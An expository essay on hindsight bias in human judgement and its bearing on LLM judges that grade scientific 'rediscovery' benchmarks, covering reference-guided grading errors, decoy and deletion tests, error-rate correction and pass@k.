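The standard experiments on the first error date from 1975. *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003), a reprint of the original paper, describes how students in Israel read a passage of about 150 words on an episode they were unlikely to know. One passage was about the war that began in 1814 between the British in India and the Gurkhas of Nepal. It mentioned that the Gurkhas were few but brave and knew the mountains, and that the older British commanders were used to fighting on plains.

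One group of 20 students read only the passage. Four other groups of 20 also read a sentence presenting one of four possible outcomes as the true one. Each of these groups read a different outcome, so three of them received false information. All the students then estimated how likely each outcome had been, given the passage.

| Outcome | Estimate by the group that read no outcome | Estimate by the group that read that this outcome happened |
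|---|---|---|
| British victory | 33.8% | 57.2% |
| Gurkha victory | 21.3% | 38.4% |
| Stalemate without a peace settlement | 32.3% | 48.0% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12.3% | 27.0% |

The British won, but students who read about a different outcome also raised their estimates for the outcome they had read about. Fischhoff ran six versions of the experiment, using two historical episodes and two cases from psychotherapy. The estimate rose in all 24 comparisons, by an average of 10.8 percentage points. Reading that an outcome had happened roughly doubled its estimated odds, which would raise a 10% estimate to about 18%. The proportional effect was larger for less likely outcomes.

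Fischhoff also asked students to rate the relevance of each statement in the passage on a seven-point scale. One statement was that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses". In one version, students who had read no outcome gave it an average of 4.28, those who had read of a British victory gave it 5.78, and those who had read of a Gurkha victory gave it 4.11. These ratings are closer to grading than the probability estimates are, because they concern what readers notice in a text. A grader who knows the target advance could similarly give too much weight to the one promising sentence in a long output.

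People can reasonably change their estimates after learning the outcome, since the outcome is evidence about the situation. Fischhoff's next two experiments tested whether people could set that knowledge aside. In one, 80 students read an outcome and had to answer as they would have without it. The average gap was still 9.2 points, not significantly smaller than the original 10.8. A grader who promises to ignore the reference statement may therefore be unable to. In the other, some of the 94 students read an outcome and then guessed the estimates of students elsewhere who had not read it. Their guesses were on average 8.7 points higher than those of classmates who did the same task without reading an outcome.

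### How large and how reliable the effect is

Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues (2004), in *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias*, combined 252 effect sizes from 95 studies and found an average of 0.39 standard deviations. At that size, a typical person who knew the outcome gave a higher estimate than about 65% of people who didn't. Christensen-Szalanski and Willham (1991), in *The hindsight bias*, analyzed 122 studies and found an average correlation of 0.17, an effect they called small. This correlation is equivalent to about 0.35 standard deviations if the groups are equal in size, so the two analyses agree fairly well.

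They also found that the bias varied with people's familiarity with the task and with the type of outcome information. "Almanac" questions, which ask for general-knowledge facts, could produce unusually large effects. An asymmetry in the data suggested to them that the main cause was cognitive rather than motivational. If so, a grader with no stake in the result could still have the bias.

Attempts to repeat Fischhoff's work have given mixed results. *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias* (2021) repeated the experiment in which students had to answer as if they did not know the outcome. With 890 participants, the average effect was 0.60 standard deviations, according to FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online catalogue of replications. But Seda and colleagues (2025), in *Hindsight Bias*, repeated it with 431 people in Brazil and found no significant difference.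 Their pooled effect across all comparisons was 0.12. The printed confidence interval, 0.07 to 0.37, is not centred on that figure, so one of these numbers may be a misprint.

FORRT lists one more failure, from 2024, but its title and main finding are so similar to those of the Brazilian study that both may come from the same project. The version of the experiment most like careful grading therefore has one large success and one or two failures. Given the meta-analyses, hindsight bias is probably real, but its size in any particular task is uncertain.

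A small average shift can still matter a great deal when most outputs lack the target advance. Suppose these outputs' apparent resemblance to the target follows a bell curve, and a grader without hindsight bias would wrongly accept the top 5%. If knowing the answer makes every output seem 0.39 standard deviations closer to the target, the false-credit rate rises to 10.5%. A shift of 0.12 would raise it to 6.4%, and a shift of 0.60 would raise it to 14.8%. These figures only illustrate how a "small" effect could double an error rate, because no one has shown that a shift measured on the outcomes of wars applies to reading model outputs.

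### Tapped tunes and muffled words

In 1990 Elizabeth Newton, a psychology doctoral student at Stanford, asked people to tap out the rhythm of a well-known tune while someone else tried to name it. The tappers expected about half the listeners to succeed, but listeners identified only two of 150 tunes, or 1.3%. Popular accounts often give slightly different figures, such as the 120 songs and 2.5% in The Pastor's Workshop's *Tappers and Listeners*, but the success rate is still far below what the tappers expected.

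Tapping conveys a tune's rhythm but not its pitches. Someone who knows the tune can supply the melody from memory and may not notice how much is missing. Newton also tested observers who knew which tune was being tapped but had never tapped or tried to guess one themselves, and they too expected half the listeners to recognise it. These observers are the best parallel to a grader, who did not write the output but knows what it is supposed to contain.

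Newton's observers misjudged how much of the tune was in the taps, which is closer to reading an idea into vague text than the error Fischhoff found. His students understood the passage about Nepal but overestimated how strongly it pointed to one outcome. Anyone who knows about photons can likewise fill in what GPT-1900's phrase "disconnected parts" leaves out. Merton's adumbrationists may have read later ideas into old books in the same way.

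Higham, Neil and Bernstein, in *Auditory Hindsight Bias*, offer an explanation of the bias based on muffled recordings of single words. A listener who doesn't know the word may think of too many candidates, since a muffled "long" sounds like "strong" or "wrong", or may think of none. Knowing the word solves both problems and makes the word feel easy to hear. The listener then attributes this ease to the recording and overestimates how many other people would recognise the word. Higham and colleagues describe four earlier experiments in which participants made this overestimate even when they were told to avoid it.

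To test the explanation, the researchers played a clear word before each muffled one, either related ("reflect" before "mirror") or unrelated ("humid" before "guard"). A related word already makes the muffled one easier to hear, so knowing the answer should add less. The bias was indeed smaller after a related word when participants judged how clear the muffled word would be to other people. By analogy, knowing the target advance might distort a grader's reading most when the output itself gives the least help, although this experiment did not involve texts.

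Newton's result doesn't estimate the false-credit rate, because her tappers really were tapping a tune and the observers misjudged what others would hear. A grader gives false credit when the idea isn't in the output at all. A 1985 experiment by John Vokey and Don Read is closer to that case. They played speech backwards, which leaves no meaningful message. Listeners seldom found phrases in it on their own, but often heard a phrase once the researchers had told them what to listen for. A decoy control applies the same logic to text.

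Knowing the answer can also help people judge correctly. A listener who knows that the muffled word is "mirror" and hears "mirror" is right. A grader who understands special relativity may recognise a complete account of it in unfamiliar terms that a reader without that knowledge might dismiss as nonsense. Withholding the reference statement from every grader would therefore reduce false credits but could increase missed ones.

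### Obviousness in patent law

Patent decisions require hindsight judgments. To qualify for a patent, an invention must not have been obvious to a person skilled in the field when the inventor applied for it. But the examiner, judge or jury decides this after reading a full description of the invention.

The law professor Gregory Mandel measured the effect of that description in a 2006 study with mock jurors. In one scenario, the problem was how to teach young baseball players to throw different pitches, and the invention was a ball with marks showing where to put the fingers.

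| Group | What the mock jurors read | Share who judged it obvious |
|---|---|---|
| Foresight | The problem and the earlier teaching aids | 24% |
| Hindsight | The same, plus the invention | 76% |
| Instructed | The same as the hindsight group, plus an instruction to avoid hindsight | 66% |

The 10-point difference between the hindsight and instructed groups was not statistically significant. In a second scenario, about a fishing lure, the figures were 23% in foresight and 59% in hindsight.

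The 52-point gap is not directly comparable to Fischhoff's 10.8, because Fischhoff averaged probabilities, whereas Mandel counted yes-or-no verdicts. A modest change in many people's opinions can change a lot of their verdicts. The foresight group also had a slightly different question. Since they did not know about the marked ball, they could only judge whether some solution would have been obvious.

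Mandel's figures show that the verdict depends heavily on whether people have seen the invention, but not which group was right. A simple solution may be good evidence that the problem was easy, and people who can't think of a solution may be too quick to assume that an expert couldn't either. A more direct test would be a rediscovery test with human solvers, giving the problem and the earlier teaching aids to baseball coaches who had never seen such a ball and counting how many proposed one.

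The European Patent Office tries to limit hindsight with a procedure called the problem-solution approach:

1. The examiner chooses the "closest prior art", usually the earlier document that offers the most promising starting point for the invention.
2. The examiner identifies how the invention differs from it, and states the technical problem that this difference solves.
3. The examiner asks whether a skilled person who started from that document and faced that problem would have arrived at the invention.

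The problem statement must not contain pointers to the solution. "How can marks on a ball help players to throw different pitches?" would break this rule because the marks are the invention, so an acceptable version would be "How can young players learn to throw different pitches?" The same rule would improve many rediscovery prompts, including the one about time dilation that Benrimoh and colleagues suggest.

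In the third step, the examiner must ask whether the skilled person would have made the invention, not just whether they could have. Anyone with a ball and a pen could have drawn finger marks. To call the invention obvious, the examiner must find something in the earlier knowledge that would have prompted a skilled person to make it in the hope of solving the problem.

This distinction also applies to near-misses, such as the invented answer about the cook and the kettle. A grader who supplies the missing conclusion credits the system for what it could have written.

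The procedure's first two steps are weak because the examiner already knows the invention when choosing the closest prior art, and then works out the problem by comparing the invention with that art. The resulting problem statement may direct attention to the right place even if it contains no forbidden words. Critics of BACON made a similar objection to its data.

### Which remedies work

The simplest remedy is to tell people to ignore what they know, but this made little difference in Fischhoff's experiment, failed to prevent the error with muffled words, and had no significant effect on Mandel's mock jurors. Participants in the Brazilian replication received the same instruction and showed no significant bias, but we can't credit the instruction because the study had no group that knew the outcome and received no instruction. General warnings about hindsight bias also have little effect,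 so a line in a grading guide that says "beware of hindsight" is weak protection.

Asking people to explain the opposite result has worked somewhat better. In a 1977 study, Paul Slovic and Fischhoff had participants read about the designs of scientific experiments. Those who also learned the results found them less surprising, and thought them more likely to replicate, than those who considered the same results as possibilities. The difference shrank, but did not disappear, when participants had to explain how the experiment could have come out the other way. The basic effect held up in a replication with 608 people. FORRT's *On the psychology of experimental surprises* gives its average size in that replication as 0.40 standard deviations.

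A grader could adapt this by writing down the best alternative reading of an output before scoring it. For "disconnected parts", that would be Newton's particles of light. The exercise takes little effort and has some experimental support, though apparently nobody has tested it on rediscovery outputs. *Hindsight Bias in Forensic Mental Health Novices and Experts* (Weber, Albrecht and colleagues, 2025) describes strategies against such biases as effective in various areas, so other strategies are still worth trying even though plain instructions have a poor record.

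In a 2007 follow-up study, however, Mandel found that giving mock jurors more detailed legal standards for judging obviousness did not remove the bias. This was true of both the suggestion test and the broader standard from the US Supreme Court. Under the suggestion test, an invention is obvious only if earlier knowledge contained some reason to combine its parts into that invention, which is similar to the European question of what a skilled person would have done.

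The European procedure is established practice, but no published experiment appears to have compared decisions made with and without it. European examiners have technical training and must give written reasons, so they may resist hindsight better than mock jurors do, or they may just write more convincing justifications for the same verdicts. The ban on pointers is worth copying even if the grader remains as biased as before, because it takes a hint away from the solver.

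American courts also consider evidence that depends less on anyone's impression of the invention, such as whether other people had tried to solve the problem and failed. Testers could use similar evidence to judge how difficult a target advance was. If several capable groups had the same information and took ten years to find the answer, a tester should hesitate to call the last step trivial, however easy it looks now. But a long delay may only mean that few people were working on the question. Such evidence also doesn't show whether a particular output contains the advance.

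Not knowing the answer is probably the most reliable protection for that decision. A patent examiner can't work this way, because they have to know what an invention is to search for earlier versions of it, but a tester can ask someone who hasn't been told the answer to summarise the outputs.

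## Language-model judges that hold the answer

Benchmarks that grade thousands of outputs usually use an LLM judge. The judge often has the answer from two sources, the reference statement that the tester puts in its prompt and its training data, which probably covered the advance too.

*Reference-Guided Verdict* (Badshah and Sajjad, 2024) describes a typical arrangement, in which the judge receives a question, the output and a reference answer, and is told to decide whether the output is correct by comparing it with the reference. The judge returns "True" or "False" with a brief explanation. A rediscovery benchmark may add a rubric. Suppose a judge with the rubric for natural selection reads the answer about weak birds dying young and replies, "Match. The answer describes differential survival, and inheritance is implied." The answer never mentions inheritance, so the judge has supplied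 the missing component.

Besides filling gaps like this, a judge could match topic words instead of claims, and so accept any text about competition and survival as natural selection. It could also ignore the reference statement and grade by what it learned in training. Controlled experiments have shown judges ignoring the reference, but the evidence for gap-filling and word-matching is thinner and comes mostly from examples.

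### Gaps and topic words

*A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) reports one clear example of gap-filling, from the Thai bar exam. A candidate reached the right conclusions but never cited Section 1023/1, the good-faith exception that decided the case. One human examiner gave the answer 1.0 because of the omission. The other two gave it 7.0 and 8.0, and one of them described the provision as "implicit but not named". The three LLM judges gave it 5.5, 5.5 and 6.0.

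All three LLM judges noticed that the citation was missing and still rated the reasoning acceptable. Closer reading would therefore not have changed their scores, but a rule requiring the provision might have. This is a single answer, so it shows that gap-filling happens but not how often. It also doesn't show that LLM judges do it more than people, since two of the three human examiners were more generous than the models.

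*Beyond Case Law* (2026), a study of Korean legal questions, reports judging that was closer to word-matching. Its LLM judge frequently accepted generic answers that left out a necessary detail, such as the Ministry of National Defense, while human graders marked them down. But the judge more often made the opposite error of rejecting good answers. It agreed with the human graders 88.3% of the time and had a false-negative rate of 10.8%. If both figures are shares of all answers, it wrongly accepted fewer than 1%. It tended to reject good answers when the official answer was short and the response gave more detail. Rediscovery tests often have the same mismatch, since they compare a one-sentence reference statement with outputs of several pages.

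Some evidence also suggests that language models have a form of hindsight bias. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (2026) cites a study by Matsuura and colleagues in which models' judgments of clinical timelines shifted with the outcome, much as Fischhoff's students changed their estimates. Those judgments were about events. Knowing a theory could plausibly also change what a model finds in a vague text, but this has not been established.

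*Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) lists several known biases of LLM judges, including a preference for longer answers and a tendency to be swayed by fake references and rich formatting. They also tend to overlook faulty reasoning when the final result is right. A judge that looked only at the conclusion could accept the invented answer about the nervous pupil as Gettier's argument, because both end by rejecting the definition of knowledge as well-supported true belief.

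### A reference that contradicts the judge's training

The best evidence that judges disregard the reference comes from *Judging Against the Reference* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, January 2026). The researchers took about 3,450 questions from four collections and replaced each correct reference answer with a wrong one. For the question of who Mowgli's main enemy is in *The Jungle Book*, one replacement for Shere Khan was Bing Russell. GPT-4o then wrote one sentence giving the original answer and another giving the replacement, and the researchers checked both by hand.

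This allows four pairings of reference and answer. The judge was told to compare the answer with the reference in the prompt, so it should accept "Bing Russell" when the reference is Bing Russell and reject it when the reference is Shere Khan. Under these instructions, the correct verdict is always obvious.

Some replacements were random answers of the same type, such as another person's name. Others were plausible mistakes written by GPT-5, such as "glaciers" instead of "volcanoes" in answer to a question about what Iceland is made of. The table gives the percentage of correct verdicts by five of the 13 judges on SciQ, a collection of science questions.

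| Judge | Original reference, then random replacement | Original reference, then plausible replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 96.0 → 36.2 | 92.0 → 78.8 |
| GPT-4o | 98.5 → 49.8 | 99.1 → 77.1 |
| Qwen-3-30B | 98.6 → 49.3 | 91.7 → 72.6 |
| Qwen-3-30B, reasoning version | 99.0 → 85.2 | 99.2 → 95.7 |
| GPT-5 | 97.6 → 95.3 | 99.4 → 98.1 |

A judge that rejected every answer would score 50%. GPT-4o came close to doing so when the replacements were random, accepting only 14% of the answers that matched the replaced reference. Qwen-2.5-72B often made the opposite mistake, accepting 77% of the answers that were true but did not match the replaced reference.

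Both mistakes could occur in a rediscovery test, because historical advances often contain claims that scientists later abandoned, such as Lavoisier's link between oxygen and acidity. If the reference statement includes that link, a judge with modern chemistry in its training data might reject an output that matches Lavoisier exactly. It might also accept an output that leaves out acidity and gives the modern view.

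Lee, Hwang and colleagues also tested whether the judges were simply bad at following instructions. When a judge had answered a question wrongly, they used that answer as the replacement reference. The drop in accuracy almost disappeared, so the judges could follow a false reference when it agreed with what they had learned.

Changing the prompt helped only a little. With random replacements on SciQ, GPT-4o's accuracy fell by 48.7 points under the original prompt. Telling the judge to rely only on the reference reduced the fall to 34.1 points, while adding worked examples left it almost unchanged at 49.2. Asking the judge to reason step by step increased the fall to 66.2 points. The researchers read 50 cases in which this reasoning had turned a correct verdict into a wrong one, and in all 50 the judge had explicitly overruled the reference. With plausible replacements, however, step-by-step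 reasoning reduced the fall from 22.0 to 17.8 points, and taking a majority vote over several such answers reduced it to 11.8.

Lee, Hwang and colleagues describe the problem as a fundamental limitation of LLM judges, but their figures suggest that it is much smaller in some newer models. GPT-5 lost at most 2.8 points on any of the four collections. The reasoning version of Qwen-3-30B also did far better than the standard version, although a smaller reasoning model, Qwen-3-4B, still lost 40 points on SciQ with random replacements. A tester with a strong current judge may rarely see this error on one-word facts. The experiment did not cover long answers that express a theory in unfamiliar terms, which leave the judge much more room for interpretation.

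### Judging with and without a reference

An early and influential test favoured giving the judge a reference answer, even though a reference can mislead it. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 grade answers to ten maths questions twice, with the answers in a different order each time. GPT-4 called a wrong answer correct in 14 of the 20 gradings. That number fell to 6 when it reasoned step by step and to 3 when it had a reference solution. GPT-4 could solve at least one of these problems when asked separately, but was misled by the wrong answer when grading.

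That result is now mainly of historical interest because the sample was small and the model is old. But newer work also finds that references help on average. *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) tested 11 open-source judges on five datasets. Judges averaged 77.7% accuracy with a method that matched answers to a reference, compared with 72.3% with a standard prompt without one. Pairs of judges also agreed more often when they used the researchers' main reference-based method (81.4% against 76.6%). Agreement does little to rule out gap-filling, though, because judges with the same reference could all fill the same gap.

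References help less when many different texts would be acceptable. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) asked the same judges to find errors using different materials. A reference helped on questions with a single answer. On news summaries, a judge with a correct reference summary did no better than one that saw only the summary under review (balanced accuracy of 0.552 against 0.565, where 0.5 is chance). Giving the judge the original article made its complaints more accurate, but adding the reference summary removed 82% of that gain. The researchers work for the company Hosho, and only 32 of the 81 predictions they tested met the standard they had set in advance, so the result needs repeating.

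A rediscovery test has one target that can be stated in many ways, which puts it somewhere between a maths question and a summary. The judge needs some description of the target, and a list of required components may be safer than an abstract, which contains extra wording and background.

Feng, Zhang and Chen (2026), in *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*, ran four LLM graders twice on the same short factual answers. The graders were least consistent when they called an answer "partial", "coarser" than the reference or impossible to judge, so near-misses are likely to get the least stable grades. Averaging several runs would reduce the random variation, but as Feng and colleagues point out, it leaves any systematic error unchanged.

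They also found that judges with only a reference list were too strict more often than too lenient. On a scale from 0 to 1, these judges scored incorrect answers an average of 0.03 to 0.07 too high and correct answers 0.16 to 0.20 too low. This suggests that a reference does not make judges accept everything. However, the study counted factually true answers as correct even if they were missing from the list, whereas a judge in a rediscovery test should reject a true statement that is not the target advance.

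Judges may also penalise hedged answers. Lee, Hwang and colleagues cite earlier work in which judges favoured answers that expressed no uncertainty. Darwin often hedged, so a judge with this bias could mark down a careful statement of his theory while passing a confident one that says less.

Showing LLM judges the human version beside the model's did not bring them closer to experts on open-ended scientific text. *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment* (Sinhahajari, Majumder and Poria, 2026) compared research questions written by models with the ones that real papers had pursued. LLM judges rated the models' questions as more novel, and more so when they scored both kinds together. Experts preferred the papers' questions. The scoring favoured the models, because it compared the best of five generated questions with a single one from the paper. If all six were equally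 good and there were no ties, one of the five would win 83% of the time, but this advantage can't explain why experts preferred the papers' questions.

None of these studies compared a judge's verdicts with and without the reference statement on outputs that contain part of a scientific theory. That experiment would be easy to run and would measure gap-filling directly.

### Why hiding the reference is not enough

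Removing the reference statement from the prompt does not remove what the judge learned in training. If a tester asked a modern model to summarise the answer about weak birds, with a prompt that doesn't mention Darwin, the summary might well use the term "natural selection", because the model was trained on many accounts of it. Anyone who read only the summary would then think the answer contained the theory. The modern judge that helped to train GPT-1900 had the same kind of background knowledge.

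One alternative is a judge whose training data ends before the discovery. For a paper published this year, a tester can often choose a capable model with an earlier cutoff. Without the reference statement, that model would have no finished theory to fill gaps in a vague output, unless it worked out the theory itself. If the tester supplied the statement, the model could fill gaps from it, but would have no other version of the advance to use instead.

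A judge that doesn't know Darwin's theory would have to be trained only on text from before 1858. Such a judge might give less false credit from hindsight, but these vintage models are small and follow instructions poorly, so it might make many more mistakes of other kinds.

No published test appears to have compared judges with different training cutoffs on rediscovery outputs. The nearest evidence is from Lee, Hwang and colleagues, who found that judges followed a replaced reference answer more closely when the question concerned facts that change quickly, presumably because the judges had weaker beliefs about those facts. This suggests that a judge whose training data did not include the advance would keep closer to the text it is given, although fast-changing questions may differ from stable ones in other ways.

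A tester should also avoid telling a modern judge where an output came from. In *The Silent Judge*, Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025) had GPT-4o choose between pairs of answers with invented labels. It chose the first answer 72% of the time when that answer was labelled as from 2025 and the other as from 1950, and 42% of the time when the labels were reversed. Labelling one answer as an expert's and the other as of unknown origin had a smaller effect, of 18 points. A judge told that an output came from a model of 1900 could therefore mark it down for its age.

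The judges' explanations never mentioned the labels and always cited qualities such as clarity or completeness. An explanation can therefore omit something that changed the verdict, so even a convincing one is weak evidence that the judge graded only the text. Earlier scores are also best kept out of the prompt. *Overview of AI Grading of Physics Olympiad Exams* (2025) cites a finding that language models shift their marks when given a human's mark.

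### Testing the judge before the test

A benchmark can measure these errors by giving its judge texts for which the right verdict is known in advance. *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (2026) provides an example of this method, though on a different subject. The researchers built 330 cases from 11 answer patterns, so they knew the correct grade for each case from how they had built it. Six of their seven LLM judges graded every case correctly, and the seventh scored 96.7%.

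These examples apply the idea to rediscovery.

| Text for the judge | Reference statement | Right verdict | Error it can reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| A complete account of natural selection | Lamarck's theory | No match | Matching topic words |
| The same account without inheritance | Natural selection | No match | Filling gaps |
| "Life reflects a subtle interplay of variation, competition and environment." | Natural selection | No match | Giving credit for expert-sounding language |
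| The complete account of "filtered" lineages | Natural selection | Match | Missing a reformulation |
| An account of oxygen as the source of acidity | Lavoisier's theory, including acidity | Match | Grading by modern knowledge |

Mismatched references need to be close to the target. Almost any judge will distinguish natural selection from continental drift, so a low false-credit rate on such pairs is weak evidence that it can reject closer mismatches. Lamarck's theory is a harder test because, like natural selection, it concerns inheritance, adaptation and the change of species.

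The deletion test is the most direct check for gap-filling. The tester takes an output that contains the whole advance and removes only the key component. For Gettier's argument, removing the final sentence of the invented harbour answer ("Being right with good reason is less than knowing") leaves the case without its conclusion. The tester should also remove an unimportant sentence from a second copy of the full output, to check that the judge isn't just reacting to a shorter text. If the judge accepts 38 of 40 complete outputs and 12 of the 40 with the component removed, its false-credit rate on these near-misses is 30%.

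A judge may also reject the shortened output for the wrong reason, such as poor style. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) tests whether judges notice superseded documents, and counts a fault as caught only if the judge names the right document and the right reason. By the same standard, the judge in the deletion test would have to report that inheritance is missing. Asking the judge to quote the passage containing each component before scoring would make this easier to check.

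Generic text should use the field's vocabulary and sound authoritative but contain none of the target's claims. The tester needs many such texts, because a judge that accepts none out of 40 could still give false credit to up to about 7% of them in the long run, which is higher than some models' overall match rate in Chen and colleagues' test.

The tester should also check that the judge receives the whole output, because the decisive claim in a rediscovery test may well come at the end. An audit in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* found that judges had graded some answers from only their first 2,000 characters, and the researchers had to grade those answers again.

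Constructed cases are usually tidier than real outputs, so a perfect score on them is a minimum requirement. The tester also needs the judge's error rates on outputs like those in the actual test. Suppose the judge accepts 40% of near-misses and 2.5% of other outputs that lack the advance. If near-misses are a fifth of all outputs that lack the advance, the overall false-credit rate is 0.2 × 40% + 0.8 × 2.5%, or 10%. If they are half, the rate is about 21%.

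### Correcting the reported rate

Once a tester has measured the judge's errors, a formula can correct the reported rediscovery rate. Rogan and Gladen published it in 1978 for estimating how common a condition is from an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to LLM judges.

The formula uses the judge's sensitivity, which is the share of outputs containing the advance that the judge accepts. The accepted outputs consist of true rediscoveries that the judge recognised and false credits:

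observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × false-credit rate

Collecting the terms that contain the true rate gives

observed rate − false-credit rate = true rate × (sensitivity − false-credit rate)

and dividing gives

**true rate = (observed rate − false-credit rate) / (sensitivity − false-credit rate)**

If the observed rate is 19%, and the judge has a sensitivity of 86% and a false-credit rate of 10%, the true rate is (0.19 − 0.10) / (0.86 − 0.10) = 0.09 / 0.76, or about 12%. These inputs are illustrative and do not describe any published judge.

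In a test with 1,000 outputs, about 118 would contain the advance and 882 would not. The judge would accept about 102 of the 118 and 88 of the 882, so nearly half of the 190 reported rediscoveries would be mistakes.

With these error rates, the uncorrected rate overstates the true rate when the true rate is below about 42% and understates it above that. Most rediscovery tests report low rates, so false credits are usually a bigger problem than missed ones.

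The correction has a margin of error of its own, because the tester has to estimate the judge's error rates from a limited number of checked outputs. Let o be the observed rate from n outputs, t the corrected rate, s the sensitivity measured on m₁ outputs that contain the advance, and f the false-credit rate measured on m₀ outputs that do not. The approximate 95% margin, from the variance that Lee, Zeng and colleagues derive, is

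1.96 × √[o(1 − o)/n + (1 − t)² f(1 − f)/m₀ + t² s(1 − s)/m₁] / (s − f)

With 500 outputs in the test, and 50 checked outputs that contain the advance and 50 that don't, the margin of error is about 11 points, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 23%. Most of this uncertainty comes from the false-credit rate. Checking 500 outputs without the advance instead of 50 would reduce the margin to about 6 points, while checking more outputs that contain it would hardly help. Lee, Zeng and colleagues recommend a small pilot to decide which kind to check more of.

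The formula needs a judge that accepts true rediscoveries at a higher rate than it gives false credit, as *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) notes. If the two rates are close, the correction becomes unstable. With a sensitivity of 30% and a false-credit rate of 15%, a one-point error in the observed rate becomes an almost seven-point error in the corrected rate.

The corrected rate is sometimes negative. For example, an observed rate of 8% with a false-credit rate of 10% gives about −3%. A tester would report this as zero, but it may mean that the estimate of the false-credit rate is wrong. The observed rate is a weighted average of the sensitivity and the false-credit rate, so it can't be lower than both, apart from sampling error. The lowest match rate among Chen and colleagues' single models was 3.4%, so their judge's false-credit rate on that model's hypotheses was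 probably no higher than about that. It could have been higher for other models.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that when a benchmark compares several models, using one set of error rates for all of them assumes that the judge behaves the same way with each. Suppose two systems both have a true rate of 12%, but one writes fluent, suggestive prose that raises the judge's false-credit rate from 10% to 20%. The judge would report 19% for one and 28% for the other. Applying the same correction to both would still leave a gap between them, even though their true rates are equal, so the tester should check outputs from each system separately.

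The correction also depends on the people who decide which checked outputs contain the advance. If they know the answer and read it into vague texts, they will label some false credits as true rediscoveries. The judge's false-credit rate will then look too low, and the corrected rediscovery rate will be too high.

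## Many attempts or one chosen answer

Even with a judge that made no mistakes, a tester would still have to decide how many attempts a system gets. Suppose a model trained on texts from before 1858 answers the question about island birds 100 times, and two of the answers contain natural selection. Someone could make three different claims about this model:

- **The theory appears somewhere among the 100 answers.** This is true.
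- **The model produces the theory in a single attempt.** This happens about 2% of the time.
- **The model ranks the theory first among its answers.** Nobody knows, because nobody asked it to choose.

### What pass@k measures

Researchers usually express the first claim as pass@k. If the k attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

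With a 2% chance per attempt, pass@100 is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or 87%.

A tester doesn't know p and has to estimate it from n attempts, of which c succeeded. Using c/n for p in this formula gives a result that is too low on average. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, gave an estimator without this bias:

**pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)**

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a, so the fraction is the chance that k attempts drawn at random from the n all failed. If one of ten attempts succeeded, half of all possible groups of five include it, so pass@5 is 50%, whereas the simpler formula gives 41%.

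*Beyond Pass@k* (2026) notes that the estimator requires independent attempts and an n reasonably large relative to k. A tester with several target advances also has to calculate pass@k for each advance before averaging. An average success rate of 2% over 100 advances could mean a 2% chance on each, which gives an average pass@100 of 87%. It could also mean certain success on two advances and no chance on the other 98, which gives an average pass@100 of 2%.

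More attempts also give the judge more chances to make a mistake. If a judge with a false-credit rate of 3% reads 100 wrong, independent outputs, it will credit at least one of them with probability 1 − 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 95%. A system that never produces the advance would almost always seem to have found it, so correcting for judge error matters even more with many attempts than with single outputs. The probability would be lower if the outputs were similar, because the judge would tend to accept all or none of, for example, 100 paraphrases of one vague sentence.

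Chen, Tworek and colleagues also measured how much the three claims differ, using an early OpenAI programming model and 164 small programming problems. The model solved 37.7% of the problems with one attempt, and at least one of 100 attempts was correct for 77.5%. When the researchers chose the attempt with the highest average log-probability per token, which requires no knowledge of the answer, the model solved 44.5%, about a sixth of the way from 37.7% to 77.5%.

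"Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code" describes pass@k as the result when an oracle that knows the tests picks the best of k attempts. In a rediscovery test, the grader with the reference statement is the oracle.

Picking the most common answer would often fail too. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) reports 10,000 attempts at each of a set of maths problems. For many problems, the correct answer appeared only rarely, so a majority vote could miss it. This is a particular concern for rediscovery, because the accepted view of the period is likely to be a more common answer than the new theory.

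### Picking the hypothesis that researchers pursued

Rajwal, Das and Ghosal (2026), in *Do LLMs Know a Good Hypothesis When They See One?*, tested selection separately from generation. They used 1,323 published papers from 12 disciplines. Each came with a survey of the background, a research question and 16 hypotheses. The paper's researchers had pursued one of these, and the other 15 were plausible alternatives. A random guess would be right 6% of the time.

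GPT-5 read all 16 hypotheses and listed the five most plausible in order. It put the real hypothesis first for 16.6% of the papers. Its next four choices included the real one for another 25%, which is no better than four random picks from the 16.

Rajwal and colleagues tested seven smaller open-weight models without asking them to choose. They measured how improbable each hypothesis was according to each model, given the background and the question, and ranked the least improbable one first, much as Levine and colleagues did with historical events. A second method used the model's raw score for each token, before conversion to probabilities. Across the seven models and both methods, the real hypothesis came first for 33.0% of the papers, about twice GPT-5's figure. The best of the 14 combinations of model and method, a one-billion-parameter model with raw scores, reached 53.1%. Rajwal and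 colleagues picked it out after seeing the results, so a repeat would probably give a lower figure.

The gap between prompting and likelihood is hard to interpret because the two methods were used on different models. The researchers could not measure likelihood for GPT-5, because its interface does not provide the probabilities, and they did not prompt the small models to choose. They also tried only one prompt. Giving the small models that prompt would show how much of the gap comes from the method.

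Likelihood may also depend on how well a hypothesis is written. Rajwal and colleagues acknowledge that the real hypotheses, which experts wrote, may be more fluent than the alternatives. A tester could check this by scoring the hypotheses without the background and the question. If the real ones still came first, the models would be responding to the prose. In a rediscovery test, one system usually writes all the candidates, so this advantage would mostly disappear.

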